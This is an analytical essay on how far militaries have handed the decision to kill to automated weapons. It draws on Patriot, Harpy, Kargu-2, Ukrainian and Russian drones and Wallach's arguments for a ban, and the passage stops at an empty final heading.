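- The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

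The soldiers fired, but according to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. On this account, soldiers launched the missile themselves, so the case is a poor example of a machine killing without approval. It does show that human approval may be a weak safeguard when the people giving it have a minute to decide and no source of information besides the computer.

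The second shootdown is a better example. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for the batteries to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, one fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18.

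The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent, or two of its eleven engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, so the chance of Patriot shooting down a given flight was about one in 20,000. Both figures are fair, and the difference between them helps explain the accidents. According to the Defense Science Board, an operating method suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

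People then took control back. The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. He thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. The Army added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but didn't lengthen their training much.

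Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the coalition suffered no losses from its caution. The Patriot case is evidence that a military will withdraw a power it has delegated to a weapon after the weapon kills the wrong people, but not that it would do so under continuing missile attack.

### Munitions that hunt for radars

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for radars. Its users let it choose the target so that it can wait for one to appear, rather than for speed. Scharre compares it with the American HARM, a radar-homing missile that stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew needs a specific target before launch. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours (nine, according to the technology site The Verge) and cover 500 kilometres. The longer search matters because radar crews switch their sets off to hide, and a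 Harpy can wait for them to switch on again.

Israel's customers for the munition have included Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China has reportedly copied the design. Because the munition targets only radars, some mistakes are unlikely. In an interview reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone warfare, remarks that a child in the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. However, the munition still can't identify people standing next to the radar.

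Few forces have followed Israel's example. The United States worked on two similar munitions in the 1990s, one for radars and one for tanks, and cancelled both. Scharre knew of only one fully autonomous loitering munition still in use. Its successor, the Harop, has a radio link that lets an operator pick the target, so human control became an option again once the link was available.

### Libya in 2020

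In the spring of 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. A panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council (2021) wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. According to the panel, such weapons had been set up to attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers took the report to describe the first time autonomous weapons had hunted people.

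This is evidence that someone used weapons capable of attacking alone, but it doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 ever did so. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made which attack, and "remotely engaged" sounds more like an operator at work. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel never said for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The Verge reported "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but the panel's text describes these as losses of their Pantsir air-defence systems.

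Both the maker and the Turkish government deny the story. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the company's denial, and the EurAsian Times reported that the company's chief executive insisted an operator has to press a button. Both the company and the government have an obvious interest in denying it, but the company also had a commercial interest in its earlier claim that the drone's machine learning could deal with targets including a "person". In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Kallenborn calls the events murky and finds it plausible that the drone can attack by itself. Jack McDonald of King's College London agrees that it could be used that way, but says we don't necessarily know whether it was.

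The drone's software settings and flight records, if anyone kept them, might show whether it was operating autonomously. Witnesses probably can't tell, because, as Kallenborn says, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode.

The benefit of autonomy is just as hard to establish. The panel thought that Turkish technology had changed the course of the war, but that technology also included air defences on frigates, remotely piloted Bayraktar drones, signals intelligence and jamming. Libya is weak evidence that militaries give up control when it benefits them, since neither the loss of control nor the benefit is established.

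### Submarines and the rule they could not follow

Submarine warfare in the two world wars is a much clearer case of militaries abandoning restraint to gain an advantage, although no machine made the decisions. Under the traditional rule, a warship could sink a merchant ship only after stopping it and getting the people on board to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its concealment, which was most of its protection, and it had no room for passengers.

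Germany restricted its submarine attacks after the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, then dropped the restrictions in February 1917, hoping to starve Britain into surrender. In 1936 the main naval powers reaffirmed limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships, and Germany accepted them too. It abandoned these limits in stages after war broke out in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

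Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, blame the practical difficulty of complying. States showed restraint at first, but abandoned it once the fighting showed them what the rule demanded. Submarine crews had to give up stealth, which was what made submarines worth having. Requiring human approval would similarly defeat the purpose of a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but not that of a drone sent to bomb a fuel depot.

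### A missile the US Navy did not want to fire

The US Navy had a fully autonomous anti-ship missile, a version of the Tomahawk, from 1982 to 1994. The Navy could launch it towards an area where Soviet ships might be, beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors. The missile would then fly a search pattern and attack a ship whose radar signature it recognised. The Navy never fired it in combat.

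Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that commanders distrusted it because a target ship could move a long way while the missile was in flight. The missile then had to search a wide area, and it couldn't reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also worried that a commander would waste an expensive missile on an empty patch of sea and might need it the next day.

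This is probably the best evidence against the claim that militaries take any advantage available. The missile worked well enough to field, and nobody had banned it. The Navy then relied on the Harpoon for anti-ship strikes, though its range was only 67 nautical miles. The newer Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can fly up to 500 nautical miles and steers itself around threats, but in the manufacturer's demonstration video, a sailor picks the enemy ships before launch, and the missile then searches only for the ship it was sent to destroy.

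The explanation rests on one officer's memory. The Soviet Union had also collapsed three years before the Navy retired the missile, so the fleet it was meant to sink was gone. And McGrath thought the risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war. He was reluctant because of unreliability and cost, and better software or a cheaper missile would weaken those reasons. But when asked what he would most like in a future weapon, he chose a data link over autonomy, so that people could update the missile's target in flight.

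### Nuclear launch and blinding lasers

Governments have a reason to automate their nuclear forces, since they may have only minutes to respond to an attack. The most famous argument against doing so comes from an incident on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, thought it odd that a surprise attack would use so few. He asked the operators of ground radars, who saw nothing. According to Scharre, Petrov still put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm.

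Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and he had no authority to launch missiles. His case supports keeping a person between the sensor and the leadership, which is a little different from keeping a person in charge of the launch. Nuclear states with well-hidden missile submarines also lose less by waiting than the short warning time suggests, because they can still retaliate after a first strike.

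American planners did delegate much of one nuclear task to a computer. Safeguard, the system from which Patriot got its automatic mode, used nuclear-armed interceptors. Hawley describes it as nearly autonomous, with the computer mostly fighting the battle once people gave the go-ahead. The United States deployed it only briefly in the 1970s. Its targets were incoming warheads, and a mistake at the edge of space seemed tolerable in a war that would already be catastrophic.

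The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has less to do with delegation and, like the submarine rule, concerns restraint in general. Governments agreed on it in 1995 under the CCW, and Scharre and Lamberth consider it remarkably successful. It gives everyone a simple line to follow. But armies gave up little, because they have many other ways to disable a soldier, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans cover weapons that aren't especially effective. Together, the two cases suggest that states keep a rule when they lose little by following it and drop it otherwise, which is roughly what a believer in the trade would predict.

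### Pilots, drones and incomplete tests

The American armed services have also turned down uncrewed weapons that looked useful. In 2004 an experimental jet, the X-45A, showed that a drone could be designed for combat missions against enemy air defences. The Pentagon scrapped the programme behind it in 2006, when money was plentiful and thousands of surveillance drones were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy kept working on a combat drone for aircraft carriers, then scaled its plans down to a surveillance aircraft and finally to a tanker, the MQ-25, for refuelling crewed jets. It did so even though Congress pressed it not to and Chinese missiles could outrange the jets on its carriers.

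Scharre attributes this to a military culture that accepted robots in supporting jobs but reserved the fighting for people. That culture is an obstacle to adopting new weapons, but it has little to do with the decision to kill. The services resisted uncrewed combat aircraft even though an operator would still have approved every shot from a remotely piloted fighter. Current American budget requests also suggest that such resistance can fade within twenty years.

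Wallach (2013) points out in *Terminating the Terminator* that, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates authorised the use of new drones before the military had fully tested them. Wallach uses this example to question the Pentagon's promise, in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, to test such weapons fully before using them. If urgent need overrode testing once, he reasons, it could do so again.

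This is fair evidence of haste, but hardly evidence that the Pentagon gave up control, because Wallach himself says the drones had "very little autonomy". An undetected fault in such a drone could crash it or give its operator a misleading picture, but a person still had to choose the target. The same haste with an autonomous weapon could leave a fault in the software that chooses the target. Wallach doesn't say which drones he means, what went wrong with them, or whether the tests were completed later, so it is hard to judge how much harm the shortcut did.

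### Where delegation has gone furthest

Militaries have delegated most where people have seconds or minutes to respond and the intended target is an object, such as an incoming missile. This supports a narrower claim than a general readiness to give up control. The ICRC described similar practice in an August 2021 statement, reprinted by Rešlová, which said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. The ICRC also reported military interest in loosening all of these limits. The fighting in Ukraine since 2022 has put far more pressure on them.

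The pattern has exceptions. Harpies and sea mines attack objects, but militaries use them because they don't know where the target will be or don't want to wait for it themselves, not because time is short. Anti-personnel landmines are a much larger exception because they are designed to attack people and stay active for years. According to Scharre, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. Most states later joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Weapons intended for use against objects can also kill people, as happened to the crews of the Tornado and the F-18.

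Militaries have tended to restore human control once it no longer put them at much of a disadvantage. Engineers added data links to loitering munitions and long-range missiles when they could, and the Air Force restrained Patriot when few enemy missiles were left to stop. If an enemy jams those links, keeping human control becomes a serious disadvantage again.

These cases are also a biased sample. Accidents lead to inquiries, so the public record contains many failures of delegation and few occasions when an officer left the automatic mode off. Secrecy hides successful delegation, and most of the documents come from the United States and Britain, which publish more than Russia or China do. People remember Petrov because he was right. A fairer test would draw on crews' records from every air-defence system with an automatic mode, including those that never had an accident. Without those records,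 the cases can show that militaries have both given up control and kept it even when that put them at a disadvantage, but not how often they do either.

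## Has the war in Ukraine removed the human from attacks?

In Ukraine, keeping a human in the loop is harder than it was in most of the earlier cases. Both armies depend on cheap drones, and both jam the radio links that pilots use. The attacks also don't let up, so neither side can restrict a weapon once the danger has passed, as American commanders did with the US Army's Patriot batteries in 2003. If jamming pushes armies to let machines choose targets, the effect should be visible here. So far, the two armies have mostly used software to fly the last part of an attack on a target that a person has chosen. A small number of reported strikes and tests have used software that chooses the target itself.

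### How jamming cuts off the pilot

Many of the drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies into the target while watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's steering commands both travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, and when the drone can no longer pick out the commands, the pilot loses control of it.

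A jammer can overpower a drone operator's signal if it is much closer to the drone. In open air, radio signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 250 metres from the drone reaches it with 400 times the strength of an equally powerful transmitter five kilometres away. Russian units exploit this with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. They also have larger jammers that cover much wider areas.

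With the portable kind, the pilot can often find and choose a target before losing contact with the drone in the last few seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second needs 15 seconds to cross 300 metres. In that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 170 metres, so a drone that keeps flying straight will miss it.

Drones can lose their links without enemy action. Hills and buildings block the signal, and the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces has complained that Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. A steep dive can also break the Starlink satellite connection between the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, and its operator, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian regiment. He spoke to Business Insider, whose report was relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

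### Keeping the pilot connected

The simplest remedy for jamming is to change frequency. The American company Skydio supplied Ukraine with a drone that couldn't do this, and Russian jamming reduced its range and hurt its reputation. A relay drone can carry the signal over a hill, though CSIS reports that relays aren't always available or reliable. Some drones fly through the jamming. The Ukrainian guidance module VGI-9 has a "cruise control" mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

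Fibre-optic cable is a more complete solution to jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming has no effect. Russia was the first to use such drones in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, often to 10 to 20 kilometres. Within that range, the pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. This is strong evidence against the claim that jamming leaves an army no choice but to remove the human.

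An army can also keep its soldiers out of an attack while people control every shot. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS reports that people operated the machines by remote control.

### Handing over the last kilometre

With terminal guidance, a drone can complete its final approach without the pilot, even if the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules, demonstrated its system to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline as it moved.

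The software has to lock onto the target before the drone flies into the jamming. According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. One kilometre is well beyond the range of a portable jammer.

The pilot gives up the chance to abort. At 20 metres a second, a drone that locks on from one kilometre away flies for another 50 seconds, long enough for a soldier to raise his hands or for a civilian car to pull up beside the truck. If the link survives, the pilot of a drone with a VGI-9 can still adjust its course slightly.

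VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack. Scouts had seen signs that a Russian drone team was moving into abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, and jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. A crew of two then sent a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The navigator confirmed the target by checking the camera picture against a digital map, and the pilot handed control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the outer wall. A person chose and approved this target, but the crew didn't know who was behind the wall, so human approval of an attack doesn't mean that anyone has seen the people it may kill.

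Software is also starting to find targets for the pilot. In Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a Ukrainian speaker praises a system that spots a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it when the pilot may not see it. The pilot can still refuse to attack, but a pilot who can't make out the target has little besides the square to base that decision on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a worryingly similar position.

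### Do the guided drones hit more often?

CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the share of attacks that hit from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial, but interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of the companies sell the modules, but the soldiers and CSIS do not, and CSIS says the study had no direct sponsor.

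If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, it takes 1/*p* drones on average to get one hit. At 15 per cent that is 6.7 drones, and at 75 per cent it is 1.3. A commander who wants to be at least 90 per cent sure of a hit needs 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one. CSIS's summary gives similar figures of one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

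The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, because the low figure describes typical pilots. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, a pilot needs 2.5 drones per hit, so guidance would save about half the drones rather than four-fifths. A hit also means landing within what drone crews call a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank, but perhaps not where its armour is thin. A fairer test would give the same crews similar targets and switch the guidance on or off at random.

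An army would have good reason to buy the module even if the makers greatly exaggerate how much it improves the hit rate. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs about $50 to $100. If the drone itself costs, say, $500, then at a hit rate of 15 per cent each hit uses up about $3,300 worth of drones. With a $100 module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, that falls to $800. The module pays for itself once the hit rate reaches 18 per cent.

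Guidance also allows more soldiers to work as pilots. CSIS reports that they can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. This partly relieves the shortage of operators, which might otherwise push an army to let machines choose targets.

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, about half a per cent of that total. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, though Ukraine had published no such target. The article calls this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", a figure that is hard to reproduce. If half the drones in a fleet of constant size become three or four times as likely to hit, the fleet makes 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

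By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones had a "target lock", according to Zhluktenko. VTC News, drawing on reporting from 2025, wrote that drones under full human control were still more numerous and caused most of the casualties. The Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but that number comes from its maker's documents.

### What people choose and what the software chooses

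CSIS warns that Ukrainians often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous", so the label is weak evidence of who picks a system's targets. The table lists claims about some of the best-known systems.

| System | What a person chooses | What the software does | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | The target | Flies the final approach | Drone makers, to CSIS |
| The Fourth Law's module (Ukraine) | The target | Tracks it and flies the final approach | The maker, with a demonstration |
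| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | The target, at least in the Borysivka attack | Flies the final approach | VTC News |
| Lyutyi (Ukraine, long range) | The target, before launch | Flies parts of the route | An operator, to CSIS |
| ZIR (Ukraine) | The target, or perhaps only a zone | Detects and tracks people and vehicles | The maker, to CSIS |
| Molniya (Russia) | A petrol station or the area around it | Picks the object to hit | Ukrainian investigators |
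| V2U (Russia) | Unclear, perhaps an area | Navigates and selects targets | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Shahed MS001 (Russia) | Unknown | Recognises objects | A Ukrainian general |

The Lyutyi shows how much human work can go into a drone that flies over 1,000 kilometres. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan covering the mission minute by minute, and that people mostly steer the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how they keep contact with a drone at that distance.

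ZIR's software recognises infantry, lorries and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. It can classify a vehicle as a minivan without identifying the driver. Its maker says the system can find and destroy targets inside a set zone without communication. This would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but the claim comes from the company selling it, which also says it is still working towards full autonomy.

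The Bumblebee may be able to do more than it did at Borysivka. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Khartiia brigade says the drone can distinguish a target using a stored database and work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that nobody chose the target, or only that nobody steered the drone after the target was locked.

International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin lets Russia's V2U drone fly and select targets on its own. The V2U also compares its camera picture with stored images of the ground, which makes it less dependent on satellite navigation. Ukrainian investigators have found the same computer in the Shahed MS001 and in the S-71M cruise missile. But the computer alone is weak evidence that a system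 operates without human control, because the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses, has one too, and its maker says that people keep the final decision.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of software choosing a target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small, mass-produced aircraft, flew towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Most other accounts repeat an investigation that The New York Times published in August, so they aren't independent evidence.

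According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the aircraft to a specific petrol station, and during the last stretch its software selected what to hit. The investigators think it was looking for propane tanks. They had several reasons to think that no pilot was involved:

- The drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio traffic from any of them, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports.
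- The recovered aircraft had no aerials for remote control.
- They carried Jetson Orin computers with no encryption. The investigators could read stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object that the software had learned to attack.

Radio silence and missing aerials show only that nobody was steering the drone. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone on a pre-programmed route wouldn't need aerials either. The claim that the software chose the target therefore rests mainly on Ukrainian specialists' examination of the code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but this doesn't establish what program was running on it. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar says that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

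If The Insider is right, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the Russian drone's software only decided which part of it to strike. That is only a little more than terminal guidance, though headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) suggest that the machine decided to attack. International Business Times instead reports that the operators sent the drone to the "general vicinity" of the station. If the software could search a whole neighbourhood for propane tanks, it played a much larger part in choosing the target. If investigators published the search area in the drone's code, that would help to settle how much the software decided.

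The software also doesn't seem to have mistaken the victims for something else. The drone hit a building on its way to the tanks, an error a human pilot could also have made. Even with perfect recognition, it would still have been attacking a petrol station. The deaths are strong evidence that Russia was willing to test such a weapon over a city, but weaker evidence that a machine made a worse decision than a person would have.

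### Ukraine's tests and its stated rules

Ukraine has also gone beyond terminal guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in 2026 against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. His admission is better evidence than marketing material because he was in a position to know, but he didn't say how the system chose its targets or what limits it had.

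Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers "in autonomous mode" as early as 2024. But Scott Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports Bondar's view, given to him in March 2025, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. The two accounts conflict if software selected the soldiers, but they are compatible if "autonomous mode" meant that the drones finished attacks on soldiers a pilot had picked.

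In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN reports Ukraine's claim that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, with warheads that armed automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases and the kind of target in advance, much as the crew of a Harpy does.

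Ukrainian officials say that a person still makes the decision to attack. CSIS describes this as the armed forces' practice and as part of their long-term plan, in which machines would eventually do nearly everything else. This commitment is less firm than it sounds, because the same study explains "human in the loop" as letting operators override a weapon. An operator who can only override is on the loop rather than in it, and jamming can prevent the override. In March 2025 Ukraine also had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so the rule looks more like a policy that commanders could relax than a law.

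Ukrainians close to the fighting give different accounts of how closely the rule is followed. Zhluktenko says that every system now in use has a human in the loop "to a significant degree". But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines. Another expects that operators will bring a drone to the right area and the drone will then search for the target alone. He thinks operators will continue to at least bring drones to the area, because a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten Ukrainian troops or civilians.

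LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons when governments failed to agree to negotiate one in November 2026. This suggests that a country can be under pressure to adopt such weapons and still prefer a rule that binds its enemy too. The evidence is weak, however, because Russia opposed binding limits and the talks needed consensus, so Ukraine could support a treaty without much risk of having to obey it soon.

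### Which steps have people handed over?

Both armies have handed the final approach to software, and Ukraine has done so on a large scale. Software also increasingly finds and identifies targets, but it still rarely selects which one to attack, as far as anyone can document. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that even campaigners for a ban told reporters in November 2026 that drones had struck targets independently only in select instances. Their statement carries some weight because they have every reason to stress how common such attacks are. Software did not also choose the area in any of the documented attacks.

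This is a smaller change than one would expect from the argument about jamming. Jamming mostly breaks the link after the pilot has seen the target, and terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable can solve that problem while still letting the pilot choose the target. On long flights the link can fail sooner, and the Crimean tests and the strikes on supply lines may be early examples of software choosing the target instead.

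Outsiders could easily be missing many more cases. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, witnesses can't tell whether a pilot or the software picked the target, and the explosion usually destroys the computer that would show it. Investigators can also learn more from captured drones about Russian target selection than about Ukrainian, because the Russian computers from Zaporizhzhia had no encryption, whereas CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it. To settle a case, investigators would need to know when the software locked on and whether a person had approved that target first. A drone that keeps its link until impact could transmit both facts, but neither army has much reason to publish them.

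## Why do Wallach and others reserve the decision to kill for humans?

A person still chose the target in most of the documented attacks in Ukraine, and Wendell Wallach wants a rule that would keep that choice with a person. In 2009 he and Colin Allen of Indiana University published *Moral Machines*, a book about teaching robots right from wrong. In *Engineering for Responsibility*, Wallach (2013) still expected new markets to open up for robots that could factor ethics into their choices. *Moral Machines* earned both men an invitation to a workshop in Berlin in the autumn of 2010, where the participants produced what Wallach regards as the first formal call for a ban.

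### The Berlin Statement

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which is unrelated to the Red Cross, organised the workshop. At the time it consisted of four academics: Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) had only proposed that governments discuss prohibiting armed autonomous machines. The Berlin Statement goes further and rejects letting machines control or decide on any use of force in a conflict. Its signatories want at least one person to be personally and legally responsible for every decision to use force and its foreseeable consequences.

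They apply this principle to decisions to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, to start a fight between military units, or to start a war. A robot that fires on another robot across a border may hurt nobody, but it could start a war in which many people die.

The signatories allow exceptions where automation has long been customary, and where there is a compelling case that it protects human life from an immediate threat. They allow none for military necessity, so an army may not argue that its robots have to fire on their own to survive or to beat an opponent's robots. The signatories accept that this could make armed robots less effective, especially against each other, and they welcome that. Their position directly answers the argument from speed, but the exception for immediate threats would probably still let a navy automate its defenses against incoming missiles.

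The statement also calls for limits on remotely controlled weapons, including their range, payload, endurance and number. A majority of the participants voted for it, and 21 people signed by name. Others disagreed with the wording or the underlying ethics, and some couldn't sign because of the institutions they worked for. (ICRAC dates the statement to October 2010, but a blog, Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), printed an extract on 25 September.)

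### From a presidential order to a ten-point plan

On 18 February 2012, Wallach thought of asking the president for an executive order making it the official American position that any weapon able to start a lethal attack by itself breaks the laws of war. He describes this in his 2015 book *A Dangerous Master*, which Salon's *Killer robots are coming next* (2015) excerpts. He never published the proposal but circulated it widely. Several former generals supported it, according to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race*, though Wallach later wrote that people had largely ignored it.

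An executive order was attractive because a president could issue it without negotiating with anyone. In an interview for io9's *The Case Against Autonomous Killing Machines*, Wallach dismissed arms control outright because, he said, three decades of talks about cruise missiles and similar weapons had achieved nothing. This is a little surprising, since he had signed the Berlin Statement, which asks for an arms control regime. He also described a "strong form" of his proposal, in which the United States would bring NATO along and extend the principle to international humanitarian law.

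In January 2013 Wallach made the moral argument in his essay *Terminating the Terminator*. He wrote that machines that pick targets and initiate "lethal and nonlethal force" are *mala in se*, or wrong in themselves. He repeated the call for an order and thought the Pentagon should also have declared a five-year moratorium on deployment. Nobody expected precise autonomous weapons within five years, but a moratorium would have given the United States time to talk to its allies and shown manufacturers that they couldn't count on a buyer. He said his principle fell short of the absolute ban that the campaign group Human Rights Watch wanted. Governments would first agree that machines must not make decisions that harm people, and then argue about which robots really act on their own.

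By 2015 Wallach had come round to an international ban, but he still wanted to establish the moral principle first because negotiating a treaty could take forever. The ten points in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) combine the two approaches:

1. Start from a moral principle instead of a definition: only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans.
2. Require real-time authorization of attacks that may kill people.
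3. Ask heads of state to declare that the weapons already violate IHL.
4. Review ambiguous cases, to settle when a weapon's actions are an extension of a commander's will.
5. Stress that some weapons will act unpredictably and that most autonomous ones will be hard to test.
6. Lead with cases that nearly everyone would ban, such as machines that can launch nuclear warheads.
7. Accept necessary exceptions, such as missile defence.
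8. Accept that new technology may justify further exceptions.
9. Use the unacceptable weapons to campaign for a broad ban, with a procedure for adding exceptions.
10. Make whoever wants an exception show that the weapon is controllable, and answer for its use.

The third point still includes the presidential order, but Wallach no longer mentions nonlethal force. He quotes his reasons from 2013 word for word but applies them only to machines that initiate lethal force. He doesn't explain the change, though he may have been matching the CCW talks, which were about *lethal* autonomous weapons. The change leaves a gap in the moral argument. If a machine may not decide to kill because it can't answer for what it does, it is hard to see why it may decide to injure someone.

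The demand for real-time authorization is close to Wallach's earlier position. In 2013 he already wanted a responsible person in the loop for any offensive strike that harms a human, and he had told io9 that a supervisor on the loop couldn't always react in time. The newer demand also explicitly rules out kill orders given in advance, which some definitions of meaningful human control would have allowed.

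### The weapons Wallach would still allow

Wallach's exceptions show how far he takes the principle.

| Weapon or use | Wallach's position |
|---|---|
| Defence against incoming missiles | Allowed |
| Protecting refugees | Would probably win acceptance as an exception |
| Attacking uncrewed submarines | Might be an exception |
| Combat zones with no civilians | Open to debate |
| Sentry gun on the Korean border | Outside a ban, according to the 2015 book; the 2017 plan doesn't list it |
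| Launching nuclear weapons | Never allowed |
| Weapons that can change their own programming | "Foolhardy" to deploy |

He limits the exemption for missile defence to shooting at uncrewed missiles, because an army can also use a defensive weapon to attack. He wrote in 2015 that the two uses often differ only in where the weapon points.

Missile defence and attacks on uncrewed submarines hardly need an exception, because the machine isn't deciding to kill anyone. The sentry gun and the robot protecting refugees do need one, since both may kill people without anyone's approval. But if machine-initiated killing is wrong in the same way as biological warfare, a good cause shouldn't excuse it, just as protecting refugees wouldn't excuse using anthrax. Wallach could drop these two exceptions, or he could say that the wrong is serious but can be outweighed, in which case "wrong in itself" is too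 strong.

Some of his remarks point to the weaker position. PrincetonInfo's *The Killer Robots Have Now Arrived* describes a South African anti-aircraft gun that malfunctioned in 2007 and killed nine soldiers, and reports that Wallach still doesn't want to restrict such defensive systems. He said he worried less about individuals dying by accident, which happens all the time in war, than about powerful, unpredictable weapons that might start or escalate a war. This is a serious argument for a ban, but it is about results. It would apply most strongly to a nuclear-armed submarine and hardly at all to a small drone that can kill one person.

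### Where Allen, Sharkey and other allies stand

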